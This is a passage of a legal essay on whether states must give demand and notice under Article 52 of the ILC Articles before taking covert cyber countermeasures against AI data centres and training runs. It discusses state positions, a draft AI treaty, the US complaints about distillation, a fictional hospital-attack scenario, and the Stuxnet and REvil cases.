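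The governments' statements give Deeks limited support. Israel's contrast between cyber operations and trade is the best evidence for a separate rule, and Canada, Denmark and Finland also suggest that cyberspace may require adjustments. But Sweden presents urgency as part of the ordinary rule, and Wright defended secrecy in every arena, not just in cyberspace. A rule that depended on whether the tool was cyber would also produce strange results. State A would have to warn State B before ordering a bank to freeze B's account, but could hack the bank's computers and freeze the same account without warning.

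### Whether the statements have changed custom

Official statements can help form custom, both as practice and as evidence of what States believe the law is. Under conclusions the Commission adopted in 2018, the practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, but no fixed number of States is required.

Shin (2025), in *National Position of the Republic of Korea*, counted only 33 national statements on international law in cyberspace by July 2025, most of them general. Shin questioned whether about forty States could set norms for the 193 members of the United Nations, and noted that a position paper does not guarantee that a government will act on it. Only fifteen of the governments in the Toolkit's collection discuss the procedure for countermeasures.

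Thirteen of those fifteen are European or North American, and the other two are Israel and Costa Rica. Brazil said in 2021 that the Commission's provisions on countermeasures went beyond custom, and wanted more discussion of whether countermeasures are lawful at all. According to EU Cyber Direct, China wants a universal consensus and distrusts common positions worked out in small groups. Colombia has asked how anyone could identify custom while some States are still forming their views.

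The statements are not consistent either. Austria, Czechia and Sweden invoke urgency, which Article 52(2) already covers, so they support the existing text. Only Britain, Costa Rica, Israel and Norway clearly base an exception on secrecy or on the risk that notice would defeat the measure. The American exception extends to the demand but depends on urgency. Canada expressly leaves the scope of notification to future practice.

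There has been similar caution in the related debate over whether uninjured States may take cyber countermeasures to help a victim. Eleven States have stated a view, and Delerue, in *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace*, found that their views varied and that States were sometimes confused about which kind of countermeasure they meant. Both teams in the GCSP paper declined to infer a change in the law from the ten statements available to them.

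The cyber debate may have strengthened the duty to give notice. In 2001 Britain and the United States denied that this duty was law, and few governments said otherwise. Ten of the States in the table now accept it as a general duty, including some that want broad exceptions. The International Court of Justice reasoned in *Nicaragua* that a State confirms a rule when it defends its conduct by appealing to an exception. Ten States are too few to settle the question, but their statements are better evidence for a customary duty with exceptions than for a general freedom to act without notice.

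An exemption from the demand has less support. Five governments would allow it, on grounds that range from urgency to Britain's reliance on covert capabilities, but their view would have to displace a condition that the Court listed in 1997. Dias seems right to conclude that the law could change only with more practice and more evidence that States accept the change as law. A State that skips the demand because its tools are secret relies on a British proposal that few others have adopted.

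### Operations that nobody knows about

Supporters of an exemption could reply that States act more often than they make public statements about their actions. If many intelligence services disable foreign servers without prior notice, that conduct might itself be a general practice.

The Commission's commentary to its 2018 conclusions makes this difficult. Other States must know of a practice for it to help form custom, though the public need not, and the commentary expresses doubt that confidential conduct can contribute before someone reveals it. Custom develops because one State acts and others accept or resist the act. If State A disables State B's server and B blames a faulty power supply, B's failure to protest does not show that it thinks A was entitled to act.

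B may know what happened even when nobody else does. A could tell B privately that it disabled the server and that the law of countermeasures allowed it to. B might object or let the matter rest, and its reaction would be some evidence of what the two governments consider lawful. But A would then have given notice, though late, so such an exchange could support a right to notify afterwards, not a right to remain silent.

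A government that admits a cyber operation without giving a legal reason does not show whether it was claiming an exemption from notice or believed that it had breached no obligation and so needed no exemption. The United States, as Delerue notes, has acknowledged offensive cyber operations against Russia in support of Ukraine. Countermeasures are only one of the possible justifications for those operations, and states rarely label their countermeasures as such.

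Leaks are even weaker evidence, because a government that will neither confirm nor defend an operation has not claimed a right to carry it out. It may have kept quiet because it thought the law allowed silence or because it knew the law forbade it. Israel maintains that a State may choose whether to disclose an attack, who carried it out and any response. A State that stays silent protects its sources, but it cannot expect other governments to treat its hidden response as a precedent.

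Secrecy can also hide compliance with the notice requirement. Demands and notices can be confidential, and a government that privately warned its opponent may not want to publish the warning. The absence of a public warning before a known cyber operation therefore does not prove that the State gave none.

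## Whether either side has broken a rule

Every step in Article 52, and every exemption from one, applies only if the target state has already broken an international obligation. Suppose Country A wants to stop Country B from training a powerful AI model. In its demand, A would have to identify an obligation that B has broken, and as of late 2026 it probably couldn't.

No treaty in force or rule of customary international law limits how capable a model a State may train or how much AI compute it may own. In *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice held that a State's armaments are subject only to limits that the State has accepted. If a State may lawfully build up its army, it is hard to see why it may not train a model that might never have a military use.

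### Corn and Jensen on Chinese AI research

In *“Attacking” Big Data* (2023), the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen asked whether the United States could lawfully interfere with the data China uses to train its AI. They asked because they regarded mass data collection as one of China's advantages in the AI race.

They first considered whether China had broken international law. They thought it extremely unlikely that AI development could amount to a use of force or an imminent armed attack, so the United States could not plead self-defence. They then considered prohibited intervention, in which one State coerces another over something that the other is free to decide for itself, such as its economic policy. Chinese research may leave the United States relatively weaker, but it does not force the American government to adopt or drop any policy. In a summary for the Lieber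 Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, they concluded that such research is not prohibited intervention in most cases. If it were, they added, that would "perhaps" allow countermeasures.

It is hard to imagine the exceptions that "in most cases" allows for. If B used a model to manipulate an election in A, the manipulation would be the wrongful act, and training the model would still have been lawful.

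Acquiring the means to coerce is different from coercing. Hendrycks and Khoja, who regard a bid for total dominance as aggression, might object that such a project is coercive from the start. But by that reasoning, every State that built nuclear weapons would have intervened in the affairs of all the others, and States do not treat nuclear arsenals that way.

### A treaty limit on training

A treaty could supply the missing rule. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, published a draft in November 2025. Article IV of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would bar parties from carrying out or permitting any training run of more than 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations, the basic calculations that chips perform. The training of some 2025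 models had already exceeded that limit. Parties would also have to report any run above 10<sup>22</sup> operations before it starts, and American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve it in writing.

Under such a treaty, A could easily write a demand: "On 3 March a company in your territory began an unreported training run. Halt it and admit inspectors." The reporting duty would be especially useful to A because B would break it at the start of the run, before anyone had trained anything dangerous. A would also not need to prove that B's government had ordered the run, since each party promises to control the companies in its jurisdiction.

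Article XI of the draft has its own complaints procedure. A party that suspects a violation notifies the other, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the drafters modelled this clause, allows ten days for the explanation. Even five days may be too long, because on the draft's figures 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at half their top speed would pass the training limit in a little over two days.

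Article XII authorises "Protective Actions", which expressly include cyber operations to sabotage AI development. States may take them only as a last resort and, except in emergencies, only after milder steps such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. The acting State must publish its purpose, targets and conditions for stopping, but only "at initiation or as soon as security permits", so the clause does not require advance warning.

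Among the parties, Article XII would largely replace the law of countermeasures. The ILC Articles give way to special rules of this kind, and a State that has agreed in advance to sabotage on these terms can hardly complain that the sabotage breaches its rights, at least where no armed force is involved.

The draft also authorises action against States outside the treaty. A treaty does not bind a State that has not joined it, so an outsider would break no rule by exceeding the limit, and the parties cannot authorise each other to violate its rights. To justify action against these States, the drafters rely on self-defence, including pre-emptive action, which goes well beyond responding to an armed attack. In a closely related text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, the drafters admit that they are "not well-versed in international law" and that governments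 do not yet have the political will to adopt such an agreement.

### Harm that crosses a border

An older rule requires each State to stop activities on its territory from seriously harming others. The classic case concerned a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, whose fumes damaged land in the American state of Washington. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held that no State may permit such use of its territory if the injury is serious and proven by clear and convincing evidence. Later decisions treat this as a duty of due diligence, which requires a government to take reasonable care but not to guarantee the result.

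Suppose a company in B loses control of an AI system, which then shuts down hospitals in A. If B's government knew of the danger and did nothing, A would have a plausible claim against B, but it would have to argue that a rule most fully developed for air pollution and shared rivers also covers software. Many governments accept a similar duty for cyber operations launched from their territory, but others doubt that it is binding law.

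Timing is a bigger obstacle. Under Article 14 of the ILC Articles, a State breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs, so A could not rely on the duty while B's model was still in training and had harmed nobody.

Environmental law offers a partial solution. In 2015 the International Court of Justice found that Costa Rica had broken international law by building a road along the San Juan River without first assessing the risk to Nicaragua, even though Nicaragua had not proved that the road did significant harm. By analogy, A could complain that B let a company train a dangerous model without assessing the risk to other countries. This is perhaps A's best argument under present law against the training itself, but A could use it only to ask B for an assessment, not to insist that B close the data centre.

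### State-run cyberattacks that use AI

If B's government attacks A's computers with the help of AI, A has a more conventional complaint. In November 2025 the American company Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool to spy on technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The AI did much of the work with little human supervision.

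The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) reports on a workshop of legal scholars that met as the news broke. Some participants worried that the speed and scale of such attacks would overwhelm States, but the workshop concluded that AI does not change these operations so fundamentally that existing law no longer covers them. The Australian Army Research Centre similarly treats AI-enabled cyber capabilities as tools of the people who use them, and judges their legality mainly by their effects in other States.

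An attack that would be unlawful if human hackers carried it out is therefore also unlawful if AI does, and A could name it in a demand. But A could demand only that B stop the attack and repair the damage. A countermeasure need not be of the same kind as the breach, so A might in principle disrupt B's AI compute to make B call off its hackers. Once B had done so and paid for the damage, A would have to let B resume training its model, however dangerous A thought the model was. The hackers in the campaign that Anthropic reported were using an American model, so disabling Chinese data centres would not have cut off their access to it.

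### Fear of a future breach

In the Danube judgment, the International Court of Justice found that Hungary had terminated the dam treaty prematurely, because Czechoslovakia was still building Variant C and had not yet diverted the river. On that reasoning, a State that builds a data centre does not break a limit on training merely because it could later use the building to exceed the limit. Supporters of AI sabotage therefore have little legal basis for acting before the danger arrives, as they want to do.

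If B has accepted a training limit in a treaty and then announces, without legal justification, that the treaty no longer binds it, the announcement is itself a serious breach under the law of treaties. A secret intelligence report that B is planning a forbidden run would not be enough to establish a breach.

A government that fears a catastrophe could plead necessity instead. This defence, in Article 25 of the ILC Articles, does not require a prior wrong, and the duties in Article 52 do not apply to it. But the act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other State. Hungary also pleaded necessity, citing the danger to drinking water and wildlife. The Court accepted that even a distant peril can be "imminent" if it is certain and inevitable, but found Hungary's fears too uncertain.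 Experts disagree widely about whether superintelligence would be catastrophic and when anyone might build it, so A would struggle to meet that test.

### Acting on a mistaken belief

Suppose B has accepted the draft treaty's limit and A estimates, from satellite images and electricity use, that a company in B has used 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train a model. A makes its demand, B denies the breach, and A takes the data centre offline for a week. The company's records later show that it used 0.9 × 10<sup>24</sup>, so B had not exceeded the limit. The Commission's commentary applies an objective standard, so A would bear the risk of its mistake and owe B compensation, however careful its estimate was.

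Such mistakes are especially likely with AI. An outside observer can estimate how many chips a building holds and how much power they draw, but the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers. A government may therefore have good reason to worry long before it can prove a breach. It is then in A's own interest to make its demand early, because B may respond by opening its records.

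### The American complaints about distillation

In 2026 the United States repeatedly accused Chinese companies of misusing American AI through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. These complaints show how far a government can protest without making a legal demand.

On 23 April the White House science office issued a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns. The office addressed it to the heads of American departments and agencies (Digital Policy Alert, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*). A day later the State Department cabled its posts around the world, telling diplomats to raise the issue with their host governments. Reuters' *US flags DeepSeek, Chinese firms over AI theft allegations* (2026) reports that the cable mentioned a separate diplomatic message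 to Beijing. The cable's stated purpose was partly to "lay the groundwork for potential follow-up" (Satter 2026).

The most detailed accusation came on 8 September in a security advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from American models, using proxy services to get round regional restrictions.

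Neither the memorandum nor the advisory is a demand under Article 52, because neither contains a request to China. The White House was instructing its own officials, and the agencies were advising American companies to detect suspicious accounts, alter their models' answers to those accounts and share intelligence.

The advisory also does not identify a breach by China. It accuses the six companies of violating American AI companies' terms of use, but those terms are private contracts, and Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) notes that distillation is not illegal. The advisory says the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", but it does not accuse the government of running them. A State is normally responsible for a company's conduct only if the company acts on the State's instructions or under its direction or control.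 Awareness could matter if China had a duty to stop distillation, but the agencies cite no such duty.

The closest thing to a rule may be the 2015 understanding between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. But that was a political commitment, and buying a model's answers through a proxy account probably does not count as theft.

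The message to Beijing at least went to the right government. If American diplomats alleged that China had broken a particular obligation and called on it to stop, the message could be a valid demand. If they only raised concerns, as a commentary in Lawfare says, it was a protest without a legal claim.

China's public replies suggest that it saw no legal claim to answer. The foreign ministry told Washington to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears", according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026). The commerce ministry said the allegations lacked a legal basis and promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States suppressed Chinese AI companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run *Global Times*. Governments often use "countermeasures" for any retaliation,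 so the ministry's response might turn out to be retorsion. *China accuses US AI firms of using its data* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Beijing had accused American companies in July of training their own models on Chinese ones.

The United States may have seen no need for a legal demand. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes the responses under discussion as export restrictions on the Chinese laboratories and financial sanctions. No general rule obliges a State to sell chips to foreign companies, so refusing to sell them is usually retorsion. A bill that a House committee approved in April would also require the government to document any material help that foreign governments gave the distillers. That evidence could later support a claim against China itself. Without such a claim, the United States could not treat its 2026 complaints as the demand required before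 a countermeasure, because China could fairly reply that nobody had told it which obligation it had broken.

### Whether the sabotage itself breaks a rule

A needs an excuse for its operation only if the operation breaches an obligation. Corn and Jensen found no rule that forbids cyber sabotage as such, just as none forbids espionage as such, so sabotage is unlawful only if it breaks some other rule. They thought corrupting training data would probably not be a use of force, but could be prohibited intervention if the United States meant to dictate China's choices. They also thought a carefully limited operation might break no rule. That conclusion depends heavily on whether sovereignty is itself a rule that a cyber operation can break, which Corn has long denied and many governments affirm.

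Kurosaki's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026) sorts governments into three groups. France and the 55-member African Union hold that any unauthorised access to computers in another State violates its sovereignty. Most Western governments and Japan require some effect, such as physical damage, loss of functionality or interference with government functions. Britain does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace, and the United States has avoided committing itself.

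If A takes B's data centre offline for a week, it violates B's sovereignty on the French view, and probably on the Japanese view too, because the centre has stopped working. On the British view, the operation is unlawful only if it breaks another rule, such as the ban on intervention. If A secretly corrupts B's training data, it also clearly violates B's sovereignty on the French view. The case is harder for governments that look for effects, because the model may seem to work normally for months. Kurosaki thinks such corruption also falls outside Britain's non-intervention rule, since it does not take away a State's freedom to choose its policies.

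The purpose of the sabotage could change that last answer. International law leaves each State to choose whether to develop AI. If A damages B's models to make B give up its AI programme, A is trying to control that choice, which looks much more like intervention. The answer is less clear if the sabotage is secret, because lawyers disagree about whether a State can coerce another that does not know what is happening to it.

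Kurosaki believes that customary law is moving towards the French and African position, and that AI will speed up the shift. The United States, for example, has treated model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, as a national security asset, so it has more to gain from a rule protecting them from foreign hackers. The prediction is reasonable, but the United States had not changed its legal position by July 2026, and Kurosaki accepts that a majority of States cannot create custom by numbers alone.

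A government that takes the narrow view of sovereignty has fewer legal grounds for complaint when it is the victim. In 2023 Britain hosted a trial in which British, American and Australian drones shared AI models and retrained them in flight. Kurosaki argues that if a rival had corrupted the data, Britain could not have pointed to a clear breach of sovereignty, and so would have had no basis for countermeasures. Likewise, if A maintains that its secret operations against B's data centres break no rule, it cannot easily call similar operations by B unlawful.

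The need for the steps in Article 52 therefore depends on both States' conduct:

| | A's sabotage would breach an obligation to B | A's sabotage would breach no obligation to B |
|---|---|---|
| **B has breached an obligation to A** | Possible countermeasure; Article 52 applies | Retorsion; Article 52 does not apply |
| **B has breached no obligation to A** | Unlawful unless A has another excuse, such as necessity; a demand cannot cure it | Unfriendly but lawful; Article 52 does not apply |

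If B is only training a powerful model, A's case falls in the bottom row. Most governments that accept sovereignty as a rule would put a week-long shutdown of a data centre in the left-hand column.

### Private owners and host States

Companies own much of the world's AI compute, but A must still send its demand to a government. If a company in B breaks a training limit that B has promised to enforce, B's government is responsible for failing to stop it. If B has made no such promise and does not control the company, the company's conduct is not B's breach. In that case, A may complain to the company or stop trading with it, but cannot take countermeasures.

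Private ownership does not protect a data centre from a lawful countermeasure against B. The commentary accepts that companies may lose business or go bankrupt as a side effect. But A may owe separate duties to the owner under an investment treaty, and the tribunals in *Corn Products* and *Cargill* refused to let a countermeasure excuse a breach of investors' rights. If the owner comes from a third country, A may also owe that country duties concerning its citizens' property, and B's wrong does not release A from those duties.

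The computers may also be in a third State, as when B's government uses rented servers in Country C to attack A. The demand to stop the attack goes to B, because B is the wrongdoer. If A then shuts down the servers, it may violate C's sovereignty, and Article 49 would not excuse that violation because it covers only obligations owed to B. On the French view of sovereignty, breaking into computers on C's territory is enough for a violation. On the effects-based view, there is also a violation if the servers stop working. C has no claim merely because its power company loses a customer, since A owes C no duty on that point.

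A could ask C for permission to shut down the servers, or ask C to disconnect them. If C knows about the attack and refuses to act, it may be breaching its duty not to let others use its territory to harm A. A would then have to send C a separate demand identifying that breach, because the letter to B does not count as a demand to C. If C knew nothing and A shuts down the servers without asking, A may owe C reparation even if all its claims about B were true.

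## Secret strikes on AI compute tested against each duty

Suppose that a State has broken an obligation, and that the injured State plans to respond in secret by interrupting a data centre's service for a few days without destroying anything, so that the response is not a use of force. Whether the secrecy is lawful depends on what the injured State hides, and on whether it hides it from the public or from the target.

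### Four kinds of secrecy

A State can make its demand confidentially, because Article 52 requires it to inform only the responsible State. Confidentiality may make the demand more likely to succeed, since a minister can give in to a private letter without looking weak at home.

The state giving notice can also hide its method and the date of the operation, which a valid notice probably need not reveal. The other government still knows who will act, over what, and how to prevent it, so it is still under pressure. But a very vague threat may sound like a bluff, so giving some idea of the scale helps the sender too.

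Secrecy is a more serious problem when the target can see that somebody has attacked its data centre but not who. (A State that has privately told the target it was responsible is not hiding its identity from the target, even if it refuses to comment to journalists.) The injured State may have sent its demand weeks earlier under its own name. But it cannot give notice without naming itself, so it can act anonymously only if one of the disputed exemptions for covert cyber operations applies.

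Corn and Jensen (2018), in *The Use of Force and Cyber Countermeasures*, list prior notice among the rules that place unrealistic constraints on States in cyberspace. Deeks, in *Defend Forward and Cyber Countermeasures*, has similar doubts, but thinks a State that gives no advance notice must still somehow make clear that its act is a countermeasure. For Deeks, notice ensures that the wrongdoer knows of the claim and understands the response as an attempt to correct its behaviour. Without notice, the wrongdoer may see the response only as a new violation and retaliate.

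Finally, a State can hide the fact that a strike happened at all. The operators see what looks like a software fault or a failed training run, and they treat it as a technical problem. Even if the injured State has sent every communication that Article 52 requires, it may still have a problem under Article 49(1), which limits the purpose of countermeasures.

### Whether a disguised malfunction can induce compliance

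The objection to hidden events has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A countermeasure must aim to change the target's conduct, by inducing it to stop its breach or repair the injury.
2. A target that does not know it faces a countermeasure cannot respond to it.
3. Therefore a malfunction that the target takes for an accident is not a countermeasure.

The first premise has good support. Article 49(1) permits countermeasures "only" to induce compliance. The Danish government likewise requires that they be intended to compel the offending State to change its behaviour. Dias adds that a measure that cannot induce the wrongdoer to stop or make reparation is unnecessary and therefore unlawful.

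The conclusion does not quite follow, because the first premise is about a State's aim and the second is about the effect. A State can aim to persuade and fail, for example when its letter is lost. The argument also needs the premise, which is hard to deny, that a State cannot be trying to persuade a government by means of something it deliberately hides from that government.

A defender of covert sabotage could dispute the first premise instead. Dias reads "induce" broadly enough to include stopping the breach directly. Several governments that commented on the drafts wrote of obtaining or securing compliance, and the Commission's reports treated direct and indirect measures as equivalent. The two can also be hard to distinguish, since a State may restrict foreign assets either to put pressure on their owner or to stop the owner from using them to commit the wrong.

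If Dias is right, secretly ruining a training run that a treaty forbade could qualify as a countermeasure, because it would end the breach even if no one knew why the run had failed.

A World Trade Organization panel read "induce" more narrowly in 2005, in a dispute over Mexico's tax on soft drinks. According to *Countermeasures*, the panel distinguished inducing compliance from enforcing it, and observed that the ILC Articles do not mention enforcement in this context. The remark is not decisive, because the panel was interpreting a trade agreement, but it fits the ordinary meaning of the word. Someone who takes back a stolen bicycle at night has not induced the thief to return it. The Commission also says in its commentary that countermeasures should not create situations that nobody can put right "whatever the response" of the target, so the drafters evidently expected the target to be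 able to respond.

The second premise is too strong, because governments do change course after failures they don't understand. If a State's model keeps failing, its ministers may get discouraged and cancel the project, which ends the breach if the project was the breach. Compliance with international law generally depends on what a State does, whatever its reasons. But the ministers may start again when they have better engineers, and they will not pay compensation in response to what they believe was a faulty cooling pump. The premise should therefore say that a target cannot comply *in order to end* a measure it does not know about. That version is sound and still counts against most disguised sabotage.

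One reply is that the target will guess. How well it can guess depends on how often the equipment fails anyway. Imagine that a government has received a demand and puts the chance of sabotage in the following week at 10 per cent, and that sabotage would certainly cause a failure. If its data centre has a serious failure in 2 weeks out of 100 without any sabotage, a failure that week makes sabotage about 85 per cent likely:

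0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02) ≈ 0.85

If the failure happens in 30 weeks out of 100, as it might with an experimental training run, the same calculation gives only 27 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show why a government may recognise an unexplained blackout as pressure and dismiss a spoiled training run as bad luck.

A State that disguises its sabotage is also trying to make the target guess wrong. If the target guesses right anyway, the State can hardly argue that the failure of its disguise made the operation lawful. The target may instead blame the wrong country.

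Another reply is that an open demand supplies the missing message. This works fairly well when only the attacker's identity is hidden. If a government receives a demand on Tuesday and suffers an unmistakable attack on Friday, it has a good idea of what the attacker wants. It works badly when the attack looks like an accident, such as a pump failure, because the target has no reason to connect the failure with the demand. A notice could even make matters worse, because a target that sees only a routine fault after the deadline passes will conclude that the other side was bluffing.

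The acting State could solve this by admitting responsibility to the target. A private message such as "the failure on Thursday was our countermeasure, and it will end when you comply" puts pressure on the target from the moment it arrives. The objection is therefore clearer against permanent disguise than against temporary disguise. For the period before the message, the State can rely only on Dias's argument about direct action or on a claim that the measure required brief secrecy.

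### An attack on hospitals

In the following story, which is fictional, B is the injured State and A the responsible one, the reverse of the airport dispute.

On 1 March 2027, AI agents begin to lock patient records in four of State B's hospitals. Surgeons postpone operations, and ambulances drive to other towns. A week later, B's investigators trace the agents to the Lindholm data centre in State A, where a unit of A's army runs them. B has a strong case that the attack is unlawful. *Scenario 06*, a hypothetical case from NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE), treats a potentially lethal cyber operation against air traffic control as undoubtedly a breach of international law, and an attack on hospitals is hard to distinguish from that.

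On 9 March, B's ambassador gives A's foreign minister a confidential note. In it, B lists the hospitals and the dates, names Lindholm, and states that the attacks are a prohibited intervention and violate B's sovereignty. B demands that A stop the agents and pay for restoring the records, and requests an answer by Friday. B does not explain how it traced the agents.

**On 12 March**, A replies that its army is not involved and suggests that criminals have rented the machines. It could switch the agents off no matter who is running them, but it does not offer to. The next day, the agents lock a fifth hospital's records. B checks its evidence again, because it acts at its own risk.

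**On 15 March**, B writes to A that it has decided to take temporary countermeasures against A's computing services unless the attacks stop by noon on Thursday. B also offers talks from the next morning and says the offer will stay open after the deadline. B has followed the order in Austria's 2024 statement, reproduced by CCDCOE, in which the injured State first calls on the other State to comply and then gives notice if it does not. On Wednesday A proposes a meeting for 24 March. B accepts, but the agents keep running.

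On the evening of **18 March**, B interrupts Lindholm's service without damaging equipment or deleting data. Within an hour the ambassador tells A's foreign ministry that this is the countermeasure B announced on Monday, and that B will end it when A withdraws the agents and agrees to pay.

**23 March: the end.** A does both, and B restores the service that afternoon.

B has given A a claim to answer, a warning, an offer of talks and a clear way to end the disruption. If A had withdrawn the agents but refused to pay, B could in principle have continued the disruption. The commentary allows countermeasures to obtain reparation alone, because otherwise a wrongdoer could avoid them by stopping in time. But keeping a whole data centre offline just to obtain payment would be harder to justify as proportionate. A pending court case would raise the separate duty to suspend countermeasures.

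B also could not lock the records of A's hospitals in return. Article 50 protects fundamental human rights, and according to the commentary, considerations of humanity rule out many forms of retaliation in kind. If A's hospitals keep their records at Lindholm, B has to leave that service running or find another target. Dias advises particular care here because the effects of cyber operations spread easily to other users.

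Article 50 also prevents B from violating the inviolability of A's embassy and its archives, partly to keep channels of communication open. An example from Deeks shows why those channels are worth protecting. Russian malware stops 20,000 people in North Carolina from voting, and the United States responds by temporarily disabling a server that handles the Russian Foreign Ministry's communications. Deeks considers this easily proportionate, and it may be. But if the United States wants an answer to its demand, disabling the server makes that harder to get, because the ministry would have to send the answer.

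The result changes with what B hides from A:

| What B hides | Demand | Notice | Offer to negotiate | Inducing compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The letters, from everyone except A | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| The method and the hour | Met | Probably met | Met | Met |
| Its authorship, from A | Met if B sent it earlier | Not met, unless an exemption applies | Not met unless B made it earlier or an exemption applies | Doubtful |
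| The whole operation | Met if B sent it earlier | Met only if B sent it beforehand | Met only if B made it beforehand | Not met, except perhaps by stopping the agents directly |

If B sends the demand on 9 March, sends no further letter, and disrupts Lindholm anonymously on 18 March, it fails to comply on 15 March, when it should have given notice. B has a respectable argument that the matter was urgent, since patients were in danger and A could have moved the agents to another data centre after a warning. The argument would have been stronger on 10 March, because by the 18th B had known for more than a week where the agents were and had been able to wait for A's reply.

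B's position worsens if A's foreign minister telephones on 19 March to ask whether B was responsible and B denies it. Until then, A may have connected the disruption with the demand. By denying responsibility, B implies that stopping the agents will not bring Lindholm back. Talks in which B lied about its own measure would also be hard to call "a genuine effort", the phrase the *Air Service* tribunal used.

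In the final variation, B sends every letter on time, then makes Lindholm's failure look like a fault in the cooling system and never reveals the truth. B has satisfied the wording of Article 52 by 15 March, but its strike on the 18th falls short of Article 49(1). The agents stop while the machines are down, so Dias's argument gives B a partial defence. But once the engineers restart the centre, the army unit can start the agents again, and A has no new reason to prevent it or to pay the hospitals.

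### Red lines and escalation ladders as standing notice

A government that fears losing surprise might prefer to warn long in advance. Deeks suggests that the United States announce in a public speech that it will take countermeasures against States that interfere with the conduct or results of its elections. After each operation, it would privately tell the target what it had done and why. The escalation ladders of Hendrycks and colleagues are another kind of advance warning. Neither the speech nor the ladders can be a demand, because they come before any breach, but either might still serve as notice.

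A policy published in advance probably does not meet the notice requirement as Article 52 words it. The injured State must notify "the responsible State" of a decision to take countermeasures. When a government publishes a policy in January, no State has yet committed the wrong, and the government has not decided what to do about any particular case. B's letter of 15 March was conditional, as such a policy is, but it concerned attacks that were already happening and a decision that B had already made.

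A published policy can still make a later notice shorter and clearer. B could have written, "Your attacks on our hospitals continue, and we have decided to take the second step in the policy we sent you in January." A would then know roughly what to expect. If urgency excused B from giving notice, the policy would at least help A recognise the disruption when it came.

Deeks's proposal relies mainly on the private message sent afterwards, which identifies the operation and the wrong. Deeks accepts that even a widely publicised speech could not guarantee that the target would understand, and notes that public warnings have had limited effect on Russia and China. The proposal fits customary law better than Article 52, because custom probably does not require advance notice. However, custom does require a demand, and neither the speech nor the later message could supply one before the countermeasure.

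The ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues describe is harder to use. In citing it, a government would largely be announcing responses to lawful conduct, and the upper rungs would also commit it to threatening force. A careful government would mention only the non-forcible step it had chosen.

Publishing a policy of covert sabotage also makes ordinary accidents look suspicious. In the earlier calculation, a government that initially thought sabotage 10 per cent likely would put the chance that an ordinary-looking training failure was an attack at 27 per cent. If a published ladder raised its initial suspicion to 40 per cent, that figure would rise to 69 per cent. The government would recognise real sabotage more often, but it would also be more likely to retaliate over a programming error. Hendrycks and colleagues seem aware of this. They class preparing cyberattacks on data centres as a "tame"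 technical problem, and defining thresholds and signalling intent as a "wicked" one, meaning that it is open-ended and attempts to solve it often create new difficulties.

### Stuxnet and REvil

Two well-known operations followed public demands. No government has acknowledged either as a countermeasure, and both may have had another legal justification or none.

In July 2006 the UN Security Council demanded that Iran suspend uranium enrichment. It repeated the demand in December, when it imposed sanctions, and in later resolutions. Iran rejected the resolutions as unlawful and continued enriching uranium. The Stuxnet worm then made centrifuges at the Natanz plant run at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Security researchers discovered the worm in June 2010. *The Cyber Road Ahead* (Watkin, 2013) associates it with the "covert" campaign against Iran's nuclear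 programme. American press reports attributed it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially acknowledged it.

Iran knew what the Council wanted. Dias thinks that an injured State may rely on such a collective demand, though it is not obvious that Iran's breach injured the United States or Israel individually. The case that Iran received notice is much weaker. The Council had warned of further measures, but it meant measures of its own that did not involve armed force, and no State told Iran that it had decided on sabotage. Six powers, including the United States, did offer to negotiate in June 2006, on condition that Iran first suspend enrichment, and Washington dropped that condition in 2009.

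The disguise is the main obstacle to treating Stuxnet as a countermeasure. According to press reports, the planners hoped that Iranian engineers would blame bad parts or their own mistakes. An engineer who did so had no reason to connect the broken centrifuges with the Council's resolutions. But the worm interfered directly with the activity the Council had told Iran to suspend, so it is the closest real parallel to secretly ruining a forbidden training run. Even if Dias's broad reading of "induce" covers such direct action, Stuxnet would probably still fail as a countermeasure, because it physically destroyed equipment and many lawyers regard it as a use of force.

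The second case concerns REvil, a Russian-speaking criminal group that locked companies' computers and demanded ransoms. At their Geneva summit on 16 June 2021, President Biden gave President Putin a list of 16 sectors that he said should be off limits to cyberattack, and the two agreed that their experts would discuss the subject. Biden told reporters afterwards that the United States would respond with cyber means if Russia violated basic norms. In early July REvil attacked customers of the software company Kaseya. On 9 July Biden told Putin by phone that Russia must act against ransomware groups on its territory and that the United States would take any necessary action to defend itself.

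REvil's websites disappeared four days later, for reasons that remain unclear. They returned in September and went down again in October, an outage that press reports attributed to an operation by American agencies and foreign partners. In January 2022 Russia arrested several suspected members of the group and said it had acted at the request of the United States.

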